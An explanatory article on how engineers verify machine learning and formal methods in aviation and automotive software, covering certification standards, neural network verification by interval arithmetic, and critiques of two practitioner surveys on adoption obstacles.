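# Practitioner surveys on verifying machine learning in safety-critical industries

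## What engineers are asked to verify, and how researchers ask them

In practitioner surveys on verifying machine learning, researchers use interviews and questionnaires to ask working engineers how they gain confidence in safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people. Most of these engineers work in aviation, car making and robotics. Manufacturers publish rather little about how they check their own products, so these surveys are one of the few ways outsiders can find out.

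Some researchers asked about formal methods, which use mathematics to specify a system and prove properties of it, while others asked about machine learning. Each group barely touched on the other's subject, so a percentage from one is no direct evidence about the other, and readers need to know which question the respondents were asked.

### Software without readable instructions

An ML component is a part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from training on data. One example is a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. An ML component usually works alongside hand-written code. In a car, the pedestrian detector belongs to the perception system, which is the sensors and software that a vehicle or robot uses to detect what is around it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault,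 Thales and other companies, describes an ML component as determined by data rather than by instructions, as a classical algorithm is.

Safety-critical industries developed their verification practices around the instructions in a program. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which dates from 2011. It sets objectives for planning, writing and verifying code, with more objectives for software whose failure would be more serious. The main standard for cars is ISO 26262, which covers a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including software. Both standards fit neural networks badly, for much the same reasons.

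Under DO-178C, engineers write requirements, break them into finer ones, and write code from those. They keep links in both directions so that every line of code traces to a requirement and every requirement to code, as *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes. Colleagues review the result. Testers then derive tests from the requirements alone, run them, and measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests exercised. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains that testers measure coverage because unexercised code points to a missing requirement or to behaviour that nobody specified.

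Modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest of the DO-178C coverage measures, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For example, a rule might sound a warning when an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Three tests meet the requirement: low with the gear up (warning), low with the gear down (no warning), and high with the gear up (no warning). A team that forgot the high-altitude test would find out from its coverage figure.

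Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The code is a routine of multiplications and additions that runs in nearly the same way for every input, while the learned behaviour is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts automatically. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an earlier finding that one randomly picked test input covered 100% of a network's code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, make the same complaint in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Code reviewers can confirm that the multiplication routine is correct but cannot tell which weight makes the network recognise a runway, so the links from requirement to code also break off at the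 weights.

Neural networks can satisfy DO-178C in some less critical software. The standard has five software levels, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Dmitriev and colleagues showed that a network can meet every objective at Level D if it stops learning before it enters service and engineers treat the trained model as a design from which they write code. This works largely because Level D drops the objectives on low-level requirements, which are the hard ones for a network to meet. Those objectives still apply to functions that could bring down an aircraft. EUROCAE (2026), the European standards body for aviation equipment, still listed ED-324, the aviation standard for machine learning, as under development in the annual report it published in June.

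Requirements can also be hard to verify because their terms are hard to define. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for the ML component of an automatic emergency brake. One requirement is that the component shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar puts the time to collision below four seconds. Engineers can check the four-second threshold, but "pedestrian" is harder to define. Delseny and colleagues looked the word up and found "a person going on foot", which leaves out wheelchair users. Looking up "person" then led to "human", and they never reached a term that needed no further definition. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes a similar problem with a formal rule that defines a pedestrian by legs, arms, a torso and a head,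 since legs and heads then need definitions too. In practice the training images partly specify what the component must recognize, which is why Delseny and colleagues want the dataset to meet the quality demands that apply to written requirements.

### Testing, simulation, monitoring and proof

Assurance means both justified confidence that a system is safe enough and the work of producing that confidence. Much of that work is verification and validation (V&V), which means checking that a system meets its requirements and that the requirements are the right ones.

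The most familiar evidence comes from testing, in which engineers run the ML component on inputs with known correct answers and count the errors. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) describe the usual form in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. The team assembles a verification dataset independently of the training data, and if the error rate exceeds the required limit, they collect more data or retrain the component. The measured error rate applies only to the inputs in the dataset, and any claim about other inputs is a statistical inference.

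That inference takes a great deal of driving when the danger is rare. Delseny and colleagues describe how ISO PAS 21448, a companion to ISO 26262 for hazards that arise without any equipment fault, determines how much testing an emergency brake needs. Engineers use field data to find the rate of rear-end collisions without the brake, then calculate how many kilometres they must record to show that the brake causes hazardous events less often than that. Suppose the benchmark is one event per million kilometres. At exactly that rate, the chance of driving three million kilometres without an event is e⁻³, or about 5%. Engineers therefore need roughly three million kilometres without an event before they can claim, with 95% confidence, that the brake's rate is below the benchmark, and they arguably have to start the count again with each new version of the software.

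Simulation is the obvious way to save the fuel used in road testing. Engineers can simulate a child running out from behind a parked van ten thousand times, in rain or at dusk, without hurting anyone. But they must also argue that the network responds to the simulated child as it would to a real one.

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the deployed system and reacts when something looks wrong. A safety cage is a runtime monitor that hands control to a simpler, conventionally verified function when the ML component may be unreliable. The one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* rejects input that does not resemble the training data. Delseny and colleagues favor using a conventional function to guard an ML one, with some reservations. Companies generally use machine learning for tasks where no conventional solution performs as well, so a good independent guard can be hard to find.

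Formal verification means proving that a system meets a stated property for every input in a defined range. It is one of several formal methods. Some studies also count static code analysis, which examines a program without running it, as a formal method, and others do not. Cofer and Miller, in *DO-333 Case Studies*, a report for NASA, applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same flight guidance system, and abstract interpretation is also the theory behind some commercial static analysers. Two engineers who run the same analyser every night could therefore honestly give opposite answers to the survey question "Do you use formal methods?"

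### One neuron, tested and then proved

A single artificial neuron can illustrate the difference between testing and proof. The example neuron takes two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes max(0, 2a − b). The function max(0, ·), which turns negative numbers into zero, is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU) and is common in neural networks.

A tester who suspects that the output never exceeds 1 might try a few points. The output is 0.5 when both inputs are 0.5, and 1 when both are 1. When a = 0 and b = 1, the sum is −1, so the output is 0. All three results are consistent with the claim, but it is false, because a = 1 and b = 0 gives 2. The bad corner is easy to guess here, but a network with a thousand inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners, and the worst case may not be at any of them.

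Interval arithmetic carries the whole range of each input through the calculation instead of one value. Under the rule in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), the lowest possible weighted sum uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. The highest possible sum uses the opposite bounds. The method then applies the ReLU to both sums.

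- Lowest sum: 2 × 0 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.
- Highest sum: 2 × 1 − 0 = 2, which the ReLU leaves at 2.

These two lines of arithmetic prove that the output lies between 0 and 2 for every possible input pair, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many pairs.

The bounds are exact here, but usually they are not. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that interval arithmetic ignores the dependencies between quantities, so its ranges tend to widen as layers accumulate. Suppose a second layer subtracts one copy of our neuron from another. The true answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as unrelated numbers between 0 and 2 and returns a range from −2 to 2, which is correct but too wide to be much use. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, describes the method as trading precision for efficiency.

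Verification tools recover some of the lost precision by splitting the problem into cases. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls a ReLU neuron active if the lower bound of its sum is above zero, inactive if the upper bound is at or below zero, and unstable otherwise. Our example neuron, with a sum between −1 and 2, is unstable. A tool can treat 2a − b > 0 and 2a − b ≤ 0 as separate cases, and in each case the neuron becomes a linear formula. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so thirty can produce up to about a billion, although good tools discard most of them early. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that the computation required by Reluplex, an early verification tool, grows exponentially with network size, which in practice limited it to small regions of the input space.

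*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of such a proof, which shows that whenever the input satisfies one condition, the output satisfies another. Its example is ACAS Xu, a benchmark built on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five input measurements and five possible advisories. One property in the benchmark is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". Engineers can write that as ranges on the five measurements and a constraint on the output.

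Engineers cannot specify "detects every pedestrian" as conditions on pixel values, because nobody knows how to define in those terms which images contain a pedestrian. For a camera network, they can typically state only a narrower property such as robustness, meaning that small changes to the pixels of one given image change the output only slightly. Robustness is worth proving, but a network that misses a pedestrian in the original image can be robust and miss the same pedestrian in every altered version.

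### Getting credit for a proof

Certification credit is a regulator's acceptance of evidence as meeting a certification requirement. Whether a proof saves money depends largely on this credit, because a company pays for the proof on top of all its usual tests unless the regulator accepts the proof in place of some of them.

Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, described the bar for formal methods as "at least as good as" the conventional approach. RTCA, the American body behind DO-178C, published the supplement that December as DO-333, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011). The European regulator, EASA, recognises both DO-178C and DO-333 in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which makes DO-178C an acceptable way to comply with the rules but not the only one. According to Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*,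 applicants can now obtain credit for formal methods without having to justify them as an alternative method. They may still have to qualify the tool by producing evidence that its output can be trusted, and Wagner and colleagues devoted a NASA project to the obstacles to qualification.

Some companies have received credit for formal methods. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that Airbus replaced unit testing of some safety-critical avionics code with formal proof, starting with programs for the A400M, A380 and A350. Those proofs check code against precise low-level requirements, which ML components lack. So when an aerospace engineer tells an interviewer that credit for formal methods is unclear, the meaning depends on whether they were discussing flight-control code or a neural network, and on whether the interview took place before or after the end of 2011.

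The term "certification" applies only loosely to cars. Delseny and colleagues point out that car equipment itself needs no certificate. A new vehicle model must conform to national and international norms, but manufacturers adopt ISO 26262 voluntarily.

### How interviews and questionnaires produce evidence

Most of the interview studies use semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher works from prepared questions but can pursue whatever comes up. The researchers record and transcribe the conversations, then code the transcripts by attaching short labels to passages ("tool too slow", "regulator undecided") and grouping the labels into themes. Careful teams have two people code the same transcript separately and compare their labels.

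*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports a typical result. Requirements specification came up in every interview, and 68% of the participants discussed it. Both figures can be right only if some interviews had several participants. Two interviewees mentioned clients who set requirements that no one could achieve, which is enough to establish that this happens. The 68% is easier to misread because it covers only those who discussed the subject, and the other 32% may hold the same views without having voiced them. Secrecy also limits what interviews can reveal, because the participants could not disclose specific target levels for their quantitative requirements.

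Everyone who answers a questionnaire gets the same wording, so silence on a topic is less of a problem. *Lessons Learnt in Conducting Survey Research* (2017) sets out the steps in order: define the objectives and the target population, decide on the sampling, design the questionnaire, and recruit participants. Many of the questions are Likert items, which people answer on an ordered scale, such as strongly disagree to strongly agree. Researchers often merge the top two answers when they report results, so "60% agreed" in a survey of 50 people may mean that 30 strongly agreed, or that 3 strongly agreed and 27 agreed.

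Survey questions with fixed wording also need to mean the same thing to every respondent, and in this field they may not. Ashmore and colleagues point out that "validation" in machine learning means the developers' own repeated evaluation of a model during training, while in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether the system meets its users' needs. A data scientist and a safety engineer could both tick "we validate our models" but mean different work.

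The larger worry is who answers the survey. Researchers need a list of the population to draw a random sample, but *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (Baltes and Ralph, 2020) observes that no suitable list exists for many questions about software development. Researchers usually settle for a convenience sample of people they can reach, such as former colleagues, members of a mailing list or visitors to a conference. They often ask those people to pass the link on, which favours the well connected. *Worse Than Spam* (2017), an account of recruiting developers for surveys, also identifies self-selection as a problem. In a survey on formal methods, that probably means too many respondents who already care about the subject.

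Baltes and Ralph reasonably defend non-random samples for interview studies. An interviewer who wants to find out which obstacles exist will learn more from twenty well-placed engineers than from twenty chosen at random. But answers from such a sample are not a sound basis for estimating what percentage of the industry faces each obstacle.

Such a percentage would be rough even if it came from a simple random sample. If 30 of 50 respondents (60%) in such a sample say they lack the skills for formal methods, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n the number of respondents. That gives 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or just under 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. If only ten of the respondents work in aviation, the margin for that group is around 30 points. The formula accounts only for random sampling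 error. A convenience sample isn't random, so its error could be much larger than 14 points without any sign of this in the data.

The response rate, the share of invited people who answered, gives some idea of how much the people who didn't answer could change a survey's result. Suppose 500 people were invited, 50 responded, and 30 of those lack the skills. The response rate is 10%, and the share of all 500 who lack the skills could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 450 lack them, to 96%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely. But when researchers post a survey link on social media, they don't know how many people saw it, so they cannot calculate even this crude range.

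### Use, promise and obstacles

Researchers in this field put three different questions to engineers: what they use, what they think promising, and what stops them from using more.

Answers about use are reports of behaviour, so in principle somebody could check them against project records, but "use" can mean anything from a single pilot project to a step in every release. Answers about promise are predictions, often about tools the respondent has only read about, and are probably the most distorted when enthusiasts volunteer. Answers about obstacles, such as skills, cost, immature tools and unclear credit, depend heavily on experience. If a questionnaire doesn't ask about experience, an engineer who gave up after spending six months trying to verify a braking controller is counted the same as one who never tried and is repeating what others say.

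An engineer's answers to the three questions can also seem contradictory when they are consistent. For example, an engineer may rate formal verification as highly promising, never use it, and name the regulator as the reason. A paper that quotes only one of these answers would make the engineer look like a supporter of formal methods, a non-user, or a critic of the certification system.

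## Thirty-one US aerospace professionals on the obstacles to formal methods, 2013

*Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) reports interviews with 31 US aerospace professionals. The US Air Force Research Laboratory funded the study to find out what was keeping aerospace companies from using formal methods more. Davis, who worked at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, and colleagues conducted the interviews by phone or in person. They asked whether the use of formal methods in each person's organisation had changed over the previous five years, what stood in the way of adoption, and how to remove those barriers.

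In the interviews, aerospace professionals gave their views on proving conventional software correct, before neural networks became a certification problem. Machine learning does not appear in the questions or in the answers Davis reports. Davis counted static code analysis as a formal method, along with model checking, theorem proving and abstract interpretation.

Eleven of the 31 interviewees worked at Rockwell Collins itself. Five came from NASA, four from Honeywell, three from the US Army, and two each from Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Galois, a research company that specialises in formal methods. One came from the software company Wind River and one from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Davis classed 14 of them as experts, 9 as novices, 5 as users and 3 as managers of users. An April 2013 poster about the same interviews, *Survey on the Barriers to the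 Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, adds that some interviewees knew of formal methods but had never used them. The researchers chose people and organisations for their known interest in formal methods or experience with them.

### What the 120 comments were about

The question about barriers was open-ended, and the researchers sorted the 120 comments into nine categories. The last column lists the most common specific complaints, with the number of comments for each.

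| Category | Comments | Share of 120 | Most common complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education | 27 | 22.5% | People need general education in formal methods (7), experts are lacking (6), people need training in applying the analysis (6) or in evaluating its results for certification (3) |
| Tools | 20 | 16.7% | Hard to use (5), not integrated with each other (4), incompatible with development tools (3), not automated enough (3) |
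| Industrial environment | 16 | 13.3% | Analysis takes too long for the project schedule (3) |
| Engineering | 11 | 9.2% | Uncertain requirements (4) |
| Certification | 11 | 9.2% | No certification credit (4), authorities reluctant to change (3) |
| Misconceptions | 11 | 9.2% | Scepticism about formal methods (3), too much emphasis on theory (3) |
| Scalability | 10 | 8.3% | No means of scaling the approach up (7), open research problems (3) |
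| Evidence of benefits | 8 | 6.7% | Decision makers see no advantage over testing (7) |
| Cost | 6 | 5.0% | Too expensive or too risky (5) |

These figures count comments, and one person could make several in the same category. The 27 education comments came from 20 people, or 65% of the sample. Davis doesn't report how many people commented in the other categories, so readers can infer only that at most 11 people (35%) raised certification and at most 6 (19%) raised cost. The education figure, 22.5% of comments, also doesn't measure how many engineers lack training, because experts made 12 of the 27 comments and were presumably talking about other people's training.

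The ranking also depends on how the researchers categorized each comment. For example, they put the three requests for training in evaluating formal evidence under education. If they had put them under certification, that category would have had 14 comments and been alone in fourth place.

Cost ranks last, which is the oddest result in the table, and its rank depends even more on how the comments were categorized. Complaints that analysis takes too long for the schedule, or that decision makers see no advantage over testing, are at least partly about cost. Adding those ten comments to the cost category would bring it to 16 and move it up to third. Few interviewees named price as a separate objection, but this doesn't show that cost hardly mattered.

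Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes how Rockwell Collins and its partners verified parts of the microcode of the AAMP5 processor in 1993 and 1994. This took about 308 hours per instruction, compared with about 38 on a later processor, the AAMP-FV. The drop came partly from reusing libraries and proof strategies, and partly from the AAMP-FV being a simpler chip designed to be verifiable. Davis reports that a lack of evidence about savings on second and later uses was not a barrier, perhaps because a third of the interviewees worked for Rockwell Collins, which had measured such savings.

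Miller's account also supports the complaints about tools. Rockwell Collins engineers working on a cockpit display system at first had to intervene by hand each time they translated a design into a form the model checker could read. Once the translation was automatic and took only minutes, the developers wrote their own properties, checked them after every design change, and found 98 errors in early versions. Three of the five people who told Davis that tools were hard to use named no other barrier, so a better interface might have been enough for them.

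Davis also compared the categories by role. Novices worried less about tools and more about misconceptions, while users and managers had no concerns about the industrial environment. The sample included only five users and three managers, so one more interviewee could have changed either pattern.

### Complaints specific to aerospace

Davis lists eight barriers as unique to American aerospace, and most concern the regulator. Interviewees said that formal methods earned no certification credit, the authorities were reluctant to change, and officials knew little about the techniques or their benefits. People needed training to evaluate proofs submitted as evidence. Nobody was sure how to qualify the tools, and authorities in different countries would have to agree on credit before a company could rely on it. Interviewees also wondered whether a certification based on formal analysis would stand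 up in court, and said that US export controls made it hard to work with foreign colleagues.

Only one of the 31 worked for the FAA, so these views of the regulator come mostly from companies and government customers.

### Was there really no credit?

"No certification credit" is the easiest of these complaints to check, because the relevant documents are dated. Under the DO-178B standard, in force from 1992, a company could propose formal methods as an alternative way to comply. Hayhurst noted in *Mending the Gap* that few developers had used them for credit. Airbus was an exception, but Moy and Ledinot explain in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013) that it had to work with the authorities to get its proofs accepted in place of unit tests, because they departed from the standard.

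RTCA published DO-333, the formal methods supplement, on 13 December 2011. The FAA recognised it nineteen months later in *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013), an advisory circular dated 19 July. The interviews took place before 18 April 2013, when the poster about them was cleared for release. The interviewees were right that the FAA had not yet recognised a standard route to credit, but "no credit" was too strong, since a company could still negotiate. Their complaint was two months out of date when Davis presented the results in September.

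DO-333 lets a company replace some tests with proof, but the company takes on other work in exchange. Suppose an engineer has to verify a function that limits a rudder command. The engineer writes a contract: if the input is between −100 and 100, the output will be between −25 and 25. A tool then proves that the code meets the contract for every input in that range. Structural coverage makes no sense here, because nobody has run any tests, so DO-333 substitutes four other activities, which Moy and Ledinot describe:

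- The team justifies every assumption behind the proof. If the sensor can deliver 120, the proof does not apply to that input.
- The team shows that the requirements are complete, meaning that they specify an output for every input condition. The contract above would probably fail, since a function that always returned zero would satisfy it.
- The team shows that no output depends on data it should not depend on, such as the cabin temperature.
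- Someone looks for code that matches no requirement, by review or by some analysis other than a formal one.

The team must also show that what it proved about the source code still holds after compilation, and Airbus still tests how the software works with the hardware. Moy and Ledinot report that proof nevertheless took less effort overall than unit testing, largely because it made maintenance easier. At Dassault Aviation, setting up a formal robustness analysis took about a person-month, roughly the same as one round of the manual analysis it replaced, so the company saved nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one. Employees of both manufacturers and of a company that sells proof tools helped write the article, so they had reasons to report success.

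The FAA recognized the supplement but stated that its circular did not oblige it to approve any particular data, and a company had to explain in its certification plan how it would apply the supplement. A company modifying software approved under an earlier version of DO-178 could generally keep using that version, unless it was introducing formal methods for the first time. Adding even one proof to such a product then meant carrying out the modification under DO-178C, which seems a good reason for engineers not to add it.

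The current circular, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), keeps a similar condition. Companies may combine formal methods with their old processes only if the FAA accepted that combination on an earlier certified project. The FAA also harmonised the text with its European counterpart as far as practical, which addresses much of the complaint about international agreement. The FAA (2026) lists the next version among its planned documents and ties it to a supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software.

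### Qualifying the tools and training the assessors

The complaint about tool qualification stayed valid for longer. Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, explains that a company must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a certification activity and nobody checks its output. The effort depends on what could go wrong. A proof tool that can at worst miss an error needs only the lowest of five qualification levels, for which the user writes down what the tool must do and tests that it does so.

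The qualification requirements are stricter if the company also uses the tool's result to justify reducing another activity. For the two most critical classes of software, the tool then moves up a level, and its developers must meet essentially the same objectives as the developers of the flight software. Few university research groups could afford that. The cost of qualifying the same proof tool can therefore range from low to very high, depending on how much testing the company hopes to drop.

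NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that formal methods tools had rarely been qualified. With the FAA's encouragement, NASA paid Rockwell Collins to study the problem from 2014 to 2016, and the team simulated the qualification of a model checker called Kind 2. Wagner and colleagues also investigated having Kind 2 write out its proof so that a separate program could check it. The company could then try to qualify that program instead of Kind 2.

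NASA addressed the assessors' lack of training too. It commissioned the flight guidance case studies by Cofer and Miller in 2012, partly to show certification authorities what formal evidence looks like.

Some companies avoid much of the argument about credit by using formal tools to produce conventional evidence. According to *Software is infrastructure*, Rockwell Collins, later Collins Aerospace, used model checkers to automate peer review and generate test cases, which can save hundreds of person-days on a large system. Because the model checkers generate ordinary tests, the company does not have to persuade anyone that a proof can replace a test.

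### Growth and proposed remedies

Despite these complaints, 18 of the 31 interviewees (58%) said their organisation's use of formal methods had grown in the previous five years. Eight said it had stayed the same, two said it had fallen and three were unsure. Davis combines the first two groups into 84% who reported an increase or no change, but three of the eight in the "no change" group said their organisation made little or no use of formal methods.

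The 58% is a share of respondents, eleven of whom were describing the same company. Using the most common answer at each organisation, the poster reports growth at six and no change at three. For the FAA and Wind River, that was one person's answer. Some of the growth may have been in static code analysis, which many engineers would not call a formal method.

Interviewees offered 76 suggestions for removing the barriers. Education was again the most common, with 29, followed by tool integration (15), evidence of benefits (9), tool capabilities (8), tool usability (6), requiring formal methods (5) and certification (4). Four people wanted undergraduate degrees to include formal methods, and four wanted customers to require them in new contracts. Two asked for industrial-sized examples with published costs and benefits, which would also have helped to show how much cost matters.

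Davis concluded that a top-level decision to use formal methods could overcome most of the barriers outside education and tools. That may be true of schedules and contracts, but it is less clear how such a decision would reduce uncertainty in requirements, the most common engineering complaint.

### A sample of interested people

The interviews are good evidence that these obstacles existed. The complaints about tools probably apply beyond the sample, since engineers with no interest in formal methods are unlikely to find the tools easier to use than enthusiasts do.

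The interviews reveal much less about why other people avoid formal methods. Seven comments were that decision makers see no advantage over testing, but these are second-hand reports about people whom Davis mostly did not interview. Those decision makers may have misunderstood the methods, or they may have compared the costs and been right. Calling the category "misconceptions" implies that they misunderstood, even though Davis notes that some of the scepticism came from past failures, which are a reason to be sceptical whether or not the next project would go better.

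The selection of interviewees probably affected the ranking too. People who already favour formal methods are likely to think that others would agree if they knew more, which pushes education up the list. Many of them have also decided that the methods are worth the price. An engineer who compared the price of a proof tool with that of another month of testing, and chose the testing, had little chance of being interviewed and might well have mentioned cost first.

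## An international questionnaire on formal methods in safety-critical work

Gleirscher, at the University of York, and Marmsoler, at the Technical University of Munich, ran an online questionnaire about formal methods from August 2017 to March 2019. They published the results in 2020 as *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, in the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*. They received 216 valid responses, seven times the number of people Davis interviewed. The respondents worked in many industries, mostly in Europe and North America, whereas Davis's interviewees came from one industry in one country.

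The questionnaire's list of formal methods ranged from theorem proving to automatic checks for bug patterns, so a respondent who had only run a static analyser could count as a user of formal methods.

### Who answered

Gleirscher and Marmsoler advertised the questionnaire in LinkedIn groups on standards such as DO-178 and ISO 26262, on mailing lists, in newsletters, and on the networking sites Xing and ResearchGate. They also personally invited more than 30 people and asked them to pass the link on. The channels had about 65,000 memberships in total. Assuming that each person belonged to at least three channels, they estimated they had reached up to 20,000 people, which gives a response rate of 1% to 2%.

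Two thirds of the respondents had more than three years' experience with formal methods, including time spent studying them, and 29 had more than 25 years. Half (108) had used formal methods in industry as engineers, consultants or managers. Some of these were also among the 72% who had used them in an academic role, a group that includes anyone who had encountered them as a student. The most useful groups for judging the sample are probably the 66 people (31%) who had only academic roles and the 23 (11%) who were engineers in industry and ticked no academic role.

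Transportation was the most common industry among respondents. That category covered cars, aircraft, trains, ships, mobile robots and drones, so readers can't separate out results for aviation or car making. The questionnaire had no question about where respondents lived, but about 40% left an email address, and most of those people were in the US, the UK, Germany or France.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler note that 216 responses exceed the 196 needed for a margin of error below seven percentage points. That calculation assumes a random sample, but theirs was a convenience sample. They also compared the first 114 responses with the last 102 and found no significant difference on the questions they tested. This is some evidence that the same channels attracted similar people throughout, but it doesn't show whether those people are typical.

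### Past use and future plans

The questionnaire covered past use, intended use and obstacles separately. Ninety-two respondents (43%) had applied assertion checking in engineering practice at least once. Assertion checking means stating conditions that must hold at certain points in a program and checking that they do. Sixty-five (30%) had applied model checking, in which a tool explores the states a system can reach, and 48 (22%) had applied theorem proving. Between 55% and 63% had used formal methods on two or more tasks for each of four purposes: clarifying a problem, writing specifications, finding errors, and assurance. Only 31% had done so for synthesis, such as generating code.

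Thirty-six people had not used formal methods in any application domain, and 19 did not intend to. Ten people were in both groups, so 26 non-users were open to starting and nine users planned to stop. In every named industry and every industrial role, more respondents intended to use formal methods than had done so before. Among researchers and lecturers, the numbers for past and intended use were almost the same.

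Gleirscher and Marmsoler conclude that respondents intend to use formal methods more, but their questions had a lower threshold for future use than for past use. They asked in which domains people had "mainly" used formal methods, and in which they would "intend or recommend" to use them. In a note on the questionnaire, the researchers added that they would also interpret an intention as the "mere possibility" of use. An engineer who works mainly on aircraft and occasionally on trains could therefore tick one box for the past and two for the future without planning to change anything.

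The questions about frequency avoid some of this problem, and their results are less striking. Respondents said whether they would use each technique less often, as often, or more often than in the past. The median answer was "as often as in the past" for every technique and every purpose. Leaving out those who didn't know, between 70% and 82% expected to use formal methods at least as often for each purpose, but this includes people who planned no increase. For most specification techniques, about as many respondents planned to use them less as planned to use them more. More respondents planned to increase than reduce their use of analysis techniques, except for process calculi, which are algebraic notations for systems that run in parallel.

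The scale is also ambiguous for non-users. Someone who has never used model checking and never will could truthfully choose either "no more or not at all" or "as often as in the past".

### Seven obstacles, rated by difficulty

Respondents rated seven obstacles as not an issue, a moderate challenge or a tough challenge. The percentages below exclude "I don't know" answers, which ranged from 23 to 37 per obstacle.

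| Obstacle | What it covers | Not an issue | Moderate | Tough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalability | Coping with large and varied systems | 9% | 23% | 67% |
| Skills and education | Knowledge of the methods, trained users | 11% | 37% | 52% |
| Transfer of results | Whether a proof about a model holds for the real code | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Abstraction | Leaving out irrelevant detail correctly | 13% | 43% | 44% |
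| Reusability | Using proofs and specifications again | 18% | 39% | 42% |
| Tools and automation | Usable notations, trustworthy tools | 12% | 50% | 38% |
| Maintainability | Keeping proofs valid as the system changes | 17% | 46% | 37% |

Scalability is rated the toughest obstacle by a wide margin. In model checking, for example, each additional on/off signal can double the number of states, so 20 signals allow about a million states and 40 allow about a trillion. Davis's interviewees, who had to think of obstacles themselves, made only 10 of their 120 comments about scalability. The two results are compatible, since an engineer may not think to mention a problem but still rate it as tough when it appears on a list.

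Tools rank sixth of seven obstacles when only "tough" answers are counted. But 88% of respondents called tools at least a moderate obstacle, level with transfer of results and just behind skills. Respondents seem to regard tools as a widespread nuisance more than a severe problem.

Respondents who planned to use formal methods less were more critical. Gleirscher and Marmsoler report tool deficiencies as this group's top obstacle, although transfer of results appears alongside it in their detailed comparison. A survey answered mostly by people who have stayed with formal methods will therefore tend to understate how many others gave up because of the tools.

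The list of obstacles did not include cost or certification credit. In a free-text box, some respondents raised resources, compatibility with existing processes and standards, or the reputation of formal methods. Four to seven people mentioned each. One person cited "high license costs", and another argued that better training and better control of requirements would improve software more than formal methods would. Gleirscher and Marmsoler treat these additions as at least moderate obstacles and say they cannot rank them more precisely. The other respondents had no chance to rate them, so these counts cannot be compared with the percentages in the table.

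Just over half of the respondents said that regulatory authorities did not motivate them to use formal methods, while about half said that their own private interest strongly motivated them. Gleirscher and Marmsoler point out that the relevant standards do not require formal methods, even for the most critical systems. Under DO-333, an engineer can get credit for a proof but does not need one to pass certification.

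### How experience changes the ratings

People with more than three years' experience rated obstacles as tough more often than newcomers did, and the difference was significant for scalability. The two groups agreed most closely on skills and transfer of results.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler made a similar comparison between practitioners and non-practitioners. They counted as a practitioner anyone who had applied at least one technique in engineering practice, including some academics. The other 46 respondents, many of them students, were non-practitioners. Practitioners worried more about scalability, while non-practitioners worried more about skills.

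The difference in scalability ratings is clear for model checking. Of the 65 people who had used it in engineering practice, 48 (74%) rated scalability as tough, compared with 80 of the other 151 (53%). These percentages count "I don't know" as "not tough", which lowers the figure for people who know less. But only 26 people gave that answer for scalability. Even if all of them were in the larger group, excluding them would raise its figure only to 64%, so "I don't know" answers can explain at most about half of the gap.

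The difference on skills is less clear in the same breakdown. Among those who had practised model checking, 48% called skills and education a tough obstacle, against 46% of everyone else. Students may worry more about their own skills, but engineers who have used model checking don't seem much less concerned about skills.

### Useful but hard to use?

The main finding is that respondents intend to use formal methods more, although they find them hard to use. Gleirscher and Marmsoler explain this with the 1989 technology acceptance model, in which people's intention to use a tool depends on its perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. Perceived usefulness tends to matter more. For example, an engineer who has to show that a railway control system can never send two trains onto the same track may put up with months of tedious proof, because no number of tests would show it.

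So there is no contradiction in principle. However, the questionnaire contained no direct questions about usefulness or ease of use, so there is no percentage to report for either. Researchers normally measure both and use them to predict intention. Gleirscher and Marmsoler instead measured intention, inferred usefulness from it, and treated the obstacle ratings as a measure of ease of use.

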